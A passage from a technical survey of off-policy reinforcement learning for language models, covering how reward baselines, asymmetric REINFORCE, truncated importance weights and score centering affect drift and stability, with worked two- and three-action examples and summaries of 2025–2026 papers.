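$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(r,\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big) - (\bar r_\mu - b)\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The drift pulls the learner toward the sampler when the baseline is below $\bar r_\mu$, pushes the learner away when the baseline is above $\bar r_\mu$, and vanishes when the baseline equals $\bar r_\mu$.

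A push away from the sampler is dangerous because it doesn't fade. If $p$ is the learner's probability of A, samples of B raise A's logit by $0.4\,b\,p$ on average. This stays close to $0.4\,b$ even when the learner would almost never pick B, because the sampler keeps supplying it. On fresh data the push would be $(1-p)\,b\,p$, which goes to zero as B disappears. Le Roux and colleagues saw this happen when they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on stored responses with rewards of 1 and −1. Unweighted REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its responses no longer contained a readable answer.

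### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately. Their algorithm, asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), is the unweighted update with a baseline slightly below the sampler's average reward. They reason that a learner has less to gain from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself, than from that policy's successes.

The sign convention for the shift varies between papers. Here the baseline is always $\bar r_\mu + \delta$, as in Arnal and colleagues' experiments, so a negative $\delta$ lowers it. Yao and colleagues subtract the shift, so their positive values correspond to negative $\delta$.

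To see what the shift does over a long run, suppose that each action $y$ has its own logit and that the sampler stays fixed. The expected change in the logit of $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y)-b\big) \;-\; (\bar r_\mu - b)\,\pi_\theta(y).$$

The first term stays constant during training. When $b$ is below $\bar r_\mu$, the second term slows the growth of an action's probability as that probability rises. Arnal and colleagues prove that the learner converges and that the result depends on the baseline.

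- **Baseline below $\bar r_\mu$.** The learner approaches
$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-b) - \tau,\ 0\big)}{\bar r_\mu - b},$$
where $\tau \ge 0$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting policy does not matter. The lower the baseline, the more actions survive, and if it is no higher than the lowest reward, $\tau$ is zero.
- **Baseline equal to $\bar r_\mu$.** The brake is gone, so each logit grows at a constant rate. The action with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-\bar r_\mu)$ ends up with all the probability, barring ties.
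- **Baseline above $\bar r_\mu$.** The second term now speeds up actions that are already probable, and the result depends on where the learner started.

Yao and colleagues give a small example in which using the average reward as the baseline makes the learner settle on the second-best action. Three actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampler picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. The learner favors the second action because its sampling probability times its reward above the baseline is $0.6 \times 0.22 = 0.132$, compared with $0.1 \times 0.42 = 0.042$ for the best action. The formula above gives the results for other baselines.

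| Baseline | Final probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19, 0.68, 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 |

The best action survives only if the baseline is below 0.4, well under the sampler's average.

In practice, the program replaces the sampler with the trained policy from time to time. Arnal and colleagues show that if the baseline starts below $\bar r_\mu$ and each round runs to its limit, the average reward never falls from one round to the next. The process reaches the best possible reward only if the baseline is below a second, lower threshold, 0.4 in this example. A very low baseline is safe but slow. The best of the three actions becomes the most probable after nine rounds with a baseline of 0, and after eighteen with a baseline of −1.

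### Tests on bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on 100 actions with random rewards between 0 and 1. The sampler's average reward was about 0.54. In a single round, the learner did better as the baseline rose toward a value somewhat below 0.54, but no baseline raised its reward above about 0.89, although the best action earned 0.999. With a baseline of 0.54 or higher, the final policy kept only one action. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, baselines of 0.5 or less gave the best results. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 gave somewhat lower final rewards, and with higher baselines the learner stopped improving after the first round.

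For language models they used the mean of eight responses per prompt plus $\delta$. If the group has $G$ responses, the expected update for a prompt is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(r,\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big) + \delta\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

so including a response's own reward in the mean only rescales the first term. Yao and colleagues derive the second term too and describe AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a penalty for leaving the sampler. The penalty also acts when all eight answers are wrong. The group mean alone would give them advantages of zero, but with $\delta = -0.1$ each gets 0.1, and the learner is trained to imitate wrong answers.

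The main experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, and the program updated the sampler only every 250 steps. When $\delta$ was negative, accuracy on the training problems rose faster the closer $\delta$ was to zero, and test accuracy followed the same pattern less strongly. Accuracy collapsed when $\delta$ was zero or higher, and sooner for larger $\delta$. Arnal and colleagues repeated the comparison between $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = -0.1$ on the Llama model, with seven runs each. All seven runs at 0 collapsed, while training at −0.1 was more stable. They recommend setting $\delta$ to about −0.1, but say larger experiments are needed.

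The collapse at $\delta = 0$ is worse than the theorem predicts, since the theorem's learner loses its variety there but can still earn a good reward. Arnal and colleagues attribute the difference to a language model answering many kinds of questions with the same parameters, so that a loss of variety on one prompt can damage its answers to others. They did observe that variety fell faster with higher baselines.

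AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO in these experiments and reached higher accuracy. GRPO differs in its clipping and normalization as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an outside test on seven mathematics benchmarks, in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE was ahead by 9 points on MATH500 and 5.4 on GSM8K, but behind by 4.5 on AMC 2023 and 4.3 on AIME 2025.

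### When a higher baseline works better

Le Roux and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how much of the total weight in the data falls on right answers. With rewards of 1 and −1, a share $p$ of right answers and a baseline $b$, this effective share is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)(1+b)}.$$

If half the answers are right and the baseline is 0.8, right answers have a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones 1.8, so the effective share of right answers is 10%. Using the average reward as the baseline always makes this share 50%, and a lower baseline raises it. Le Roux and colleagues got the best accuracy with a share of 10–20%, which requires a baseline well above the average reward, and accuracy dropped markedly when the share exceeded 50%.

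The likely reason is that their algorithm does use importance weights. It multiplies the gradient of each wrong answer by its importance ratio, truncated at 1. As the learner's probability of giving a wrong answer approaches zero, so do the ratio and the answer's effect on the update. Wrong answers are then safe to learn from, and the learner uses them more when the baseline is high. The advice to lower the baseline therefore applies to updates in which the effect of wrong answers never fades.

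A difference in sign has also caused some confusion about AsymRE. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that put more weight on failures, and reports that such methods learn quickly at first but later lose accuracy and diversity. This classification is right for a positive $\delta$, but Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative one, which puts more weight on successes. The finding is therefore not evidence against lowering the baseline.

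### Two ways to keep the optimal policy in place

A shifted baseline can keep training stable without leading to the best policy, as the three-action example shows. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask what an off-policy update needs so that the optimal policy is at least a stationary point, where the expected update is zero. They consider all updates of the form

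$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $y$ is a whole response, $\omega$ is any weight, and $b$ may depend on the prompt and the current policy but not on the response. $R$ is either the plain reward or the reward minus a KL penalty. They prove that only two routes are open.

The first is importance weighting of the whole response. At the optimal policy, $\omega(y)$ must be proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$ for every response whose reward differs from the baseline. Using this ratio throughout training gives the true gradient, but the ratio's variance typically grows exponentially with response length.

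The second route uses no weights and changes the objective instead. Suppose the goal is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - V^*)/\beta}, \qquad V^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

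The constant $V^*$ is called the *optimal soft value*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = V^* \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

The left-hand side is the reward after the penalty. At the optimal policy it is the same for all responses, because a response with a higher reward also has an equally larger penalty for deviating from the reference. If the baseline equals $V^*$, every advantage is zero at the optimal policy, so the update is zero no matter which policy generated the data.

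In the two-action example, suppose the sampler (0.6, 0.4) is also the reference and $\beta = 1$. The optimal probability of A is then about 0.803. At this optimal policy, the penalized reward is $1 - \log(0.803/0.6) = 0.71$ for A and $0 - \log(0.197/0.4) = 0.71$ for B. A learner at the optimum stays there if the baseline is 0.71, but with a baseline of 0 its expected update is −0.14, back toward the sampler.

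The sampler's average plain reward, 0.6, is therefore too low for this purpose. Zhang shows that when the sampler is the reference, the soft value is the sampler's average reward plus $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)$, or $0.6 + 0.11$ here.

Cao and colleagues don't need to know $V^*$ in advance, because they subtract the group mean of the *penalized* rewards, which equals $V^*$ once the learner is optimal. They show that this amounts to reducing the variance of the penalized rewards among the sampler's responses to each prompt. The variance is zero at the optimal policy. It can also be zero for other policies if the sampler never produces some responses, so the guarantee depends on which responses the data cover.

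Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, instead estimate $V^*$ directly from the group:

$$\hat V^* = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

This value lies between the group's mean reward, which it approaches for large $\beta$, and its highest reward, which it approaches for small $\beta$. The algorithm, OAPL, penalizes distance from the current sampler and discards all stored responses whenever the sampler changes, so each estimate uses data from only one policy. On programming problems, with a lag of up to about 400 gradient steps, OAPL matched a publicly available model trained with a modified GRPO while using about a third as many responses. On three mathematics competitions, it beat GRPO with importance weights. That comparison used the highest accuracy each run reached, averaged over three runs, so it gives little evidence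 about whether accuracy held up afterward.

Liu reaches the same constant from a different starting point. He considers a program that computes its ratios relative to a reference policy even though the data came from another source. The solution then usually favors actions that are common in the data. Learning a factor $V(s)$ for each state along with the policy removes this bias. With a KL penalty, $\beta \log V(s)$ at the solution is the soft value of the advantages.

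### What the stationarity test leaves out

An update can fail the test of Cao and colleagues and still lead to the optimal policy. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy in the two-action example always picks A. With a baseline of 0.3 and no importance weights, the expected update at that policy is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, so the policy isn't stationary by their definition. But the update points toward A, so the learner still approaches the optimal policy. In the three-action example, the same kind of update with the average reward as its baseline does lead to the wrong action. The proposition shows which updates have a guarantee at the optimum, and the others have to be checked case by case.

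The second route also requires that the prompt and the model's tokens fully determine what happens. This holds for ordinary text generation, but an agent may get different results from the same search query. Luck then affects the reward, and no policy can make the penalized reward equal for lucky and unlucky episodes. The optimal policy is generally no longer stationary under the group-mean version. Zhang derives a version that works token by token and remains valid with random tool outputs.

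### A lower baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues then add the shift $\delta$ to the group mean of the penalized rewards. As in AsymRE, a negative $\delta$ adds a term that trains the learner to imitate the sampler. They interpret this as *pessimism*, a standard principle for learning from a fixed dataset. A learner may overestimate the reward of responses of a kind that is rare in the dataset, so a pessimistic learner treats them as about as bad as the data allow.

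They formalize this as a game. One player chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses a reward function that makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with the sampler. The opponent incurs a penalty for contradicting the observed rewards. This leaves it little freedom where data are plentiful, but where data are sparse it can assign low rewards with little penalty, so the best policy avoids those responses unless the data support them. Under certain conditions, minimizing the loss behind the shifted update gives the same policy as solving this game.

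The shift weakens the coverage assumption needed for a guarantee. Without the shift, the bound on the distance from the optimal objective requires *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the data must include, with reasonable frequency, the responses favored by every policy the learner could represent. This is a very strong assumption for a language model. With the shift, *single-policy coverage* is enough, so the learned policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. In both cases the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts.

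These results don't directly justify AsymRE as Arnal and colleagues ran it, because the guarantee needs the KL penalty, which they didn't use. Cao and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent the optimal policy, that its probabilities stay within a bounded factor of the reference policy's, and that it can represent certain mixtures of any two of its policies. They analyze the policy that minimizes the loss on a fixed dataset, but a real training run keeps collecting new data and may stop far from that minimum.

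The theorem's shift is also much smaller than the one Arnal and colleagues used. For $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, the theorem uses $\delta = -(m-1)/(2m\sqrt{n})$, which is about −0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Arnal and colleagues' −0.1 corresponds to −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than ten times as large. The theory supports the direction of the shift and suggests that it should shrink as the data grow, but it doesn't explain why −0.1 worked.

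### An error to remove or a control to set

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the drift as an error and proposes removing it. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, so it carries no information about which responses succeeded. Arnal and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately keep a small part of it.

The case for removing the drift is strongest when it is unintended. In the two-action example, adding 1 to both grades, which changes them from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1, reverses the direction of training. A developer who wants to keep the policy close to the sampler can add a KL penalty and set its strength separately, so that it doesn't depend on where the reward scale starts.

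But even without the drift, the remaining update isn't the true gradient. In the three-action example, a baseline of 0.58 removes all of the drift, yet the learner still settles on the second-best action because the sampler tried the best one too rarely. A learner that trains for long on the same sampler's data needs some restraint, from a lower baseline, an explicit penalty, clipping or more frequent updates of the sampler. A lower baseline is the simplest to implement because it needs neither importance ratios nor a reference model.

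Drift was still present in the seven collapsed runs at $\delta = 0$, because the group mean cancels it only for the response as a whole. Partway through a response, the chance of success is usually higher or lower than the prompt's average. When it is higher, the group mean is too low a baseline and the drift pulls the next token toward the sampler's choices; when it is lower, the group mean is too high and the drift pushes the next token away from them. The runs therefore show that a group-mean baseline was unsafe with data up to 250 steps old, but they don't show how an update without drift at any token would have performed.

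## Truncated importance weights and score centering (2025–2026)

Weighting each stale sample by its importance ratio makes the expected update the same for every baseline again. But exact weights are so noisy that most programs cap the large ones or discard the samples that have them, which makes the expected update depend on the baseline.

### What a cap does to the invariance

Write $w(a) = \pi_\theta(a)/\mu(a)$ for the importance ratio, with $\mu$ as the sampler and $\pi_\theta$ as the learner. Weighting the scores by $w$ turns an average over the sampler's actions into an average over the learner's:

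$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a) = 0.$$

A baseline that doesn't depend on the action therefore drops out, just as it does on fresh data. Now suppose the program replaces $w$ with a modified weight $f(w)$. *Truncated importance sampling* uses $\min(w, c)$ for some cap $c$. *Masked importance sampling* keeps $w$ inside a chosen interval and sets it to zero outside. The baseline then contributes $-b\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(w)\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$. Since the exact weights would contribute zero, this equals

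$$b\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w - f(w))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

This term includes only the actions whose weights the program has changed. Le Roux and colleagues derive it for a cap, which changes the weights of actions the learner picks more than $c$ times as often as the sampler does. A positive baseline makes these actions even more probable, while a negative one holds their probabilities back. Le Roux and colleagues compare a negative baseline to a soft KL penalty that applies only when the learner has moved far enough from the sampler.

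In the two-action example, action A has reward 1 and action B has reward 0. The sampler picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while the learner assigns them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.12 + 0.20\,b$ |
| Exact | 1.33 | 0.5 | $0.16$ |
| Capped at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | $0.144 + 0.016\,b$ |
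| Discarded above 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | $0.16\,b$ |

The cap removes most of the baseline's influence, and only a baseline below −9 would reverse the update. Discarding is much worse here because it removes every sample of A. The update's direction then depends only on B, and any negative baseline makes the better action less probable.

### Why programs don't use exact weights

The exact weight of a response is the product of its token ratios. A common measure of the damage this does is the *effective sample size* of a batch,

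$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of responses when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single weight dominates. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, so that learner and sampler typically differ by about 4% on a token. In a large batch of responses with $T$ tokens, the effective share is then about $e^{-0.0016\,T}$. That is 20% at 1,000 tokens and 0.17% at 4,000.

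Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, observed this while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a sampler up to ten updates behind. They capped whole-response weights at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse the longest. The effective sample size shrank first, then the divergence between the two policies jumped and accuracy fell.

They responded with two changes. One multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share, relative to its value in on-policy training. The other is the baseline that gives the weighted update the least noise:

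$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the score of response $i$. With equal weights this is the formula of Greensmith and colleagues. Together the changes let stale training match synchronous training. On mathematics problems with tool use, the model reached 27.8% on AIME 2025 in 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% in 420. Huang and colleagues treat the baseline purely as a way to reduce variance, which would be right for exact weights and a baseline fixed in advance. Their program caps the weights and computes $b^*$ from the same batch, so the baseline also moves the expected update, and its benefit need not come from lower noise alone.

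Token-level weights avoid the product, but some ratios on rare tokens are still very large. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes capping and masking as accepting a small bias to greatly reduce variance.

### Mismatch between training and inference software

Importance weights matter even when training never uses stale data. Policy-gradient training of a language model usually uses an inference engine to generate text quickly and a separate training program to recompute each token's probability and obtain gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities. This *training–inference mismatch* makes nominally on-policy training off-policy.

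*Beyond Precision* (2026) traces the mismatch to rounding, which can change a sum when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. In one four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2 because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2 each time. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, and the two programs can choose different ones.

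The differences are small but not negligible. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 per token between an unmodified engine and the training program for a seven-billion-parameter model (*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*). If the log-ratios are normally distributed, this corresponds to the 4% in the calculation above.

Developers can shrink the mismatch by sharing low-level code between the two programs or by switching both to a more precise number format. But they often knowingly make it larger through *quantization*, which stores the engine's numbers in eight or four bits so that more responses fit in memory and generation uses fewer resources.

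Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this numerical error from the effect of stale parameters. They evaluate each token a third time, with the training program but the sampler's older parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y)}{\mu(y)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

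In their runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the lag grew with the learner's updates. They also warn that the ratio is wrong from the start if the engine reports probabilities for a distribution other than the one it sampled from. This can happen when the engine excludes unlikely tokens from sampling.

### Different weights for right and wrong answers

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) doesn't try to restore the invariance. Le Roux and colleagues consider methods that limit a response's importance ratio to one range if its reward is positive and to another if it is negative. Unweighted REINFORCE fixes the ratio at 1 in both cases, and ordinary truncation lets it vary between 0 and 1 in both. TOPR fixes it at 1 for positive rewards and truncates it for negative ones.

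The objective provably has an upper limit if the weight of a wrong answer can fall to zero. With any higher floor and some negative rewards, it has no upper limit, because training can always increase it by lowering a wrong answer's log-probability further. Right answers get full weight because an importance ratio near zero would leave the learner with almost no gradient from a good answer to which it currently assigns low probability.

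For a baseline between 0 and 1, TOPR's expected update in the two-action example is

$$0.6\,(1-b) \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times b \times 0.8 = 0.12 + 0.04\,b.$$

The baseline still matters, but only a fifth as much as it does without weights.

The baseline also sets the effective share of right answers in the data, and training worked best when that share was 10–20%. To test whether the weight or the number of right answers matters, Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at about the same effective share in both. Accuracy was slightly higher when they reached a given share by selecting responses instead of adjusting the baseline. They suggest that a high baseline helps partly by shifting weight toward hard questions, which have more wrong answers.

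In the default setting, exact importance weights did as well as TOPR's truncated weights because a limit on the gradient norm hid the noise from the exact weights. With that limit raised from 1 to 100 and 60% wrong answers in the data, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but exact weights increased the share of bad responses from 12% before training to 31%.

### Drift under a constant reward

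Marek and Ryabinin begin by asking why rounding errors can make reinforcement learning collapse when supervised training works well even on text from a completely different model. With rewards of 1 and 0, no baseline and a sampler that never changes, reinforcement learning is the same as supervised training on the successful responses. The sensitivity must therefore come from some way in which reinforcement learning departs from these conditions.

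Marek and Ryabinin imagine an environment that gives every response a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. On-policy, the expected update is zero. When the sampler $\mu$ differs from the policy $\pi_\theta$, the expected update equals the average score under the sampler, $\bar s = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is generally not zero. Stale data cause the same drift, here viewed at a single point in a response. For other rewards, the drift is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\,\bar s$, and they call the rest of the update, the covariance of reward and score, the *signal*.

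When the average reward is positive, drift pulls the learner toward the sampler. If the sampler is fixed, the drift stops once the learner matches it. But in online training, the program keeps copying the learner's parameters to the sampler, and each copy reintroduces the numerical error.

A policy with one logit shows the difference. Suppose quantization always makes the sampler's logit 0.1 higher than the logit in the parameters it received. The learner starts at a probability of 0.5 for action A, every action earns 1, and the learning rate is 1. With a fixed sampler, the learner moves to 0.525 and stays there. If the program refreshes the sampler after every step, the sampler's logit is always 0.1 above the learner's, so the learner keeps moving toward A. In expectation, it reaches about 0.86 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 1,000, although A is no better than the alternative.

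In an experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Marek and Ryabinin added a small fixed error to the sampler's parameters. When the sampler was never refreshed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. Those rewards were the least stable when the sampler was refreshed, and subtracting the group mean was the most stable. This fits their account, because subtracting the group mean greatly reduces the average advantage and therefore the drift.

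On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own responses while a fixed teacher model scores every token. The advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it vanishes as the student approaches the teacher, and the drift vanishes with it. Yu and colleagues found that distillation kept its quality with over 200 times the mismatch of an unmodified engine and failed at about twice that level, while two reinforcement-learning methods failed at about 12 and 60 times. Corrections at individual tokens could prevent the reinforcement-learning failures but didn't improve distillation. When distillation did fail under added noise, the larger change was in the text the sampler had produced before each token, which these corrections don't correct for.

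### Why the group mean leaves drift at individual tokens

The group mean cancels drift only for the response as a whole. The chance of success changes as the model generates the response, so some drift remains at individual tokens.

Suppose the first token of a response chooses a good or a bad method, each with probability 0.5. A good method leads to a right answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.5. After a good method, the model also chooses between two wordings, A and B, which have no effect on the answer. Let the sampler and learner have the probabilities from the earlier example, so the average score for this choice is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.2$. The expected advantage after a good method is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and half of all responses get that far. The expected update to the wording is therefore

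$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times (-0.2) = -0.04.$$

Training shifts the learner toward the sampler's wording, though neither wording is better. If the model faced the same choice with the same probabilities after a bad method, the expected advantage would be −0.4 and the two effects would cancel. In a real model, the mean score differs from one context to the next, so the effects generally don't cancel.

### Subtracting the average score

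Score centering leaves the reward alone and subtracts $\bar s$ from the score:

$$(r - b)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) - \bar s\big), \qquad \bar s = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v),$$

where $y$ is the sampled token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The centered score averages to zero under the sampler, so the drift disappears at every token and the expected update is the same for every baseline. In the example with A and B as actions, the scores of 0.2 and −0.8 become 0.4 and −0.6. The expected update is

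$$0.6\,(1-b) \times 0.4 + 0.4\,(-b) \times (-0.6) = 0.24.$$

A value function that gave the exact chance of success at every token would also remove the drift, but it would require training. Score centering needs only the probabilities that the two programs already compute.

Storing all of those probabilities would be impractical. With Qwen3's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each would need about 20 terabytes. The engine therefore records only its $k$ most probable tokens, the set $H$, with $k = 128$. For the rest, the program assumes that the sampler's probabilities are proportional to the learner's, with a factor $\rho$ that makes the total come to one. Because the scores average to zero under the learner, the sum over the rest follows from the sum over $H$, and

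$$\bar s \approx \sum_{v \in H} \big(\mu(v) - \rho\,\pi_\theta(v)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v).$$

In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, $k = 128$ and even $k = 32$ worked as well as using the full vocabulary, and training took at most 1% longer than with other methods.

### Quantized samplers

The largest test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. All methods shared the group-mean baseline and differed only in the correction. With an eight-bit floating-point sampler, uncorrected training was stable and reached an accuracy of 58%, about the same as the corrected methods. When Marek and Ryabinin also reduced the engine's cache of earlier computations to four-bit floating point, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps and the run with masked weights failed late in training. Score centering and truncated weights performed nearly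 the same, reaching 52% and 51%. These two methods separated only in the harshest setting, with an eight-bit integer sampler and a four-bit integer cache, where score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12% and every other method less than 5%.

These figures come from the training responses, which the quantized engine generated, so part of the fall from 58% to 30% may reflect a worse engine rather than a worse learner. The ranking in the harshest setting is based on four runs with score centering and three with truncated weights.

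Marek and Ryabinin chose such severe errors because milder ones did not separate the best methods within a practical number of steps. They treat short runs with a large mismatch as a stand-in for long runs with a small one. Tests with artificial noise on a 0.6-billion-parameter model partly support this, since runs collapsed earlier with more noise. Training with truncated weights was stable at the lowest noise level but failed after about 180 steps at the next level and about 40 at the highest. But the responses had at most 1,024 tokens, so it is still unclear how the methods compare on long responses with ordinary rounding errors.

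### Stale samplers

Score centering removes drift, but the remaining signal is a covariance under the sampler, while the true gradient is a covariance under the learner. In the two-action example, the centered update stays at 0.24 however far the learner moves. When the learner picks A with probability 0.99, the true gradient is only 0.0099. Importance weights correct this mismatch. With a cap of 2, neither action's weight reaches the cap, so the weighted update equals the true gradient exactly.

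One can combine the two methods by centering the weighted score:

$$(r-b)\,\Big(f(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) - \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]\Big).$$

This removes drift for any choice of $f$. When Marek and Ryabinin refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps, the combination did better than score centering alone. They recommend it whenever the learner can move far between refreshes.

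Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with three runs of 40 steps per method. Their stale sampler kept its initial parameters throughout. They measured each trained model's distance from an on-policy one, in multiples of the usual distance between two on-policy runs. On-policy training raised accuracy on arithmetic puzzles from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | Distance, quantized | Accuracy, quantized | Distance, stale | Accuracy, stale |
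|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

They attribute the pattern to how each error develops. Quantization adds an error of nearly constant size. With a stale sampler, the bias left after centering enters the next update, which moves the learner further from the sampler and makes the next bias larger. Importance weights interrupt this process only while they stay moderate. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with weights began to diverge from on-policy training at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues therefore refresh the sampler at that threshold, which prevented collapses in their runs.

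PPO withstood stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's test but failed badly in Li and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues measured PPO's ratios relative to the learner just before each batch, so clipping limited each step but not the total distance from the sampler.

### The covariance as the target

Score centering and baselines look like separate devices, but Han and Hu show that both estimate the same quantity. For programs that modify their weights, they propose a covariance as the target, because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change it:

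$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\big(r,\; f(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big).$$

It equals the true gradient when the whole-response weights are exact or the policies are identical. In the two-action example with weights capped at 1.2, it is 0.1536, slightly below the true gradient of 0.16.

Centering either the reward, as a baseline does, or the score, as score centering does, is enough to estimate their covariance without bias. When the weights apply to whole responses, subtracting the group mean from the rewards is sufficient, up to its usual constant factor. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every weighted score changes nothing. The example is consistent with this, since a leave-one-out baseline averages 0.6 and $0.144 + 0.016 \times 0.6 = 0.1536$. Score centering would add nothing here, and it would be impractical because computing the average score of whole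 responses requires a sum over all possible responses.

With token-level weights the argument fails, because each response passes through different contexts and so has a different total of mean scores. Han and Hu prove that the group mean then adds an extra term to the expected update,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(r,\; \sum_t \bar s_t\Big),$$

where $\bar s_t$ is the average weighted score at token $t$. This is the drift from the example with two wordings. With weights capped at 1.2, the average score there is −0.016 instead of −0.2, and the unwanted update shrinks from −0.04 to −0.0032. It would be zero with exact token weights.

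They therefore recommend the group mean alone for whole-response weights, and score centering for token weights that the program caps or masks. With score centering, any constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged, even with only one response per prompt. But a poor baseline can add a lot of noise, so the group mean is still sensible when a prompt has several responses.

Neither correction guarantees that an update improves the learner. The theory behind token-level weights guarantees that, for a small enough step, the new learner is better than the current *sampler*. If quantization or staleness has made the sampler worse than the current learner, the new learner can be better than the sampler but still worse than the current learner.

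### Adding a KL penalty

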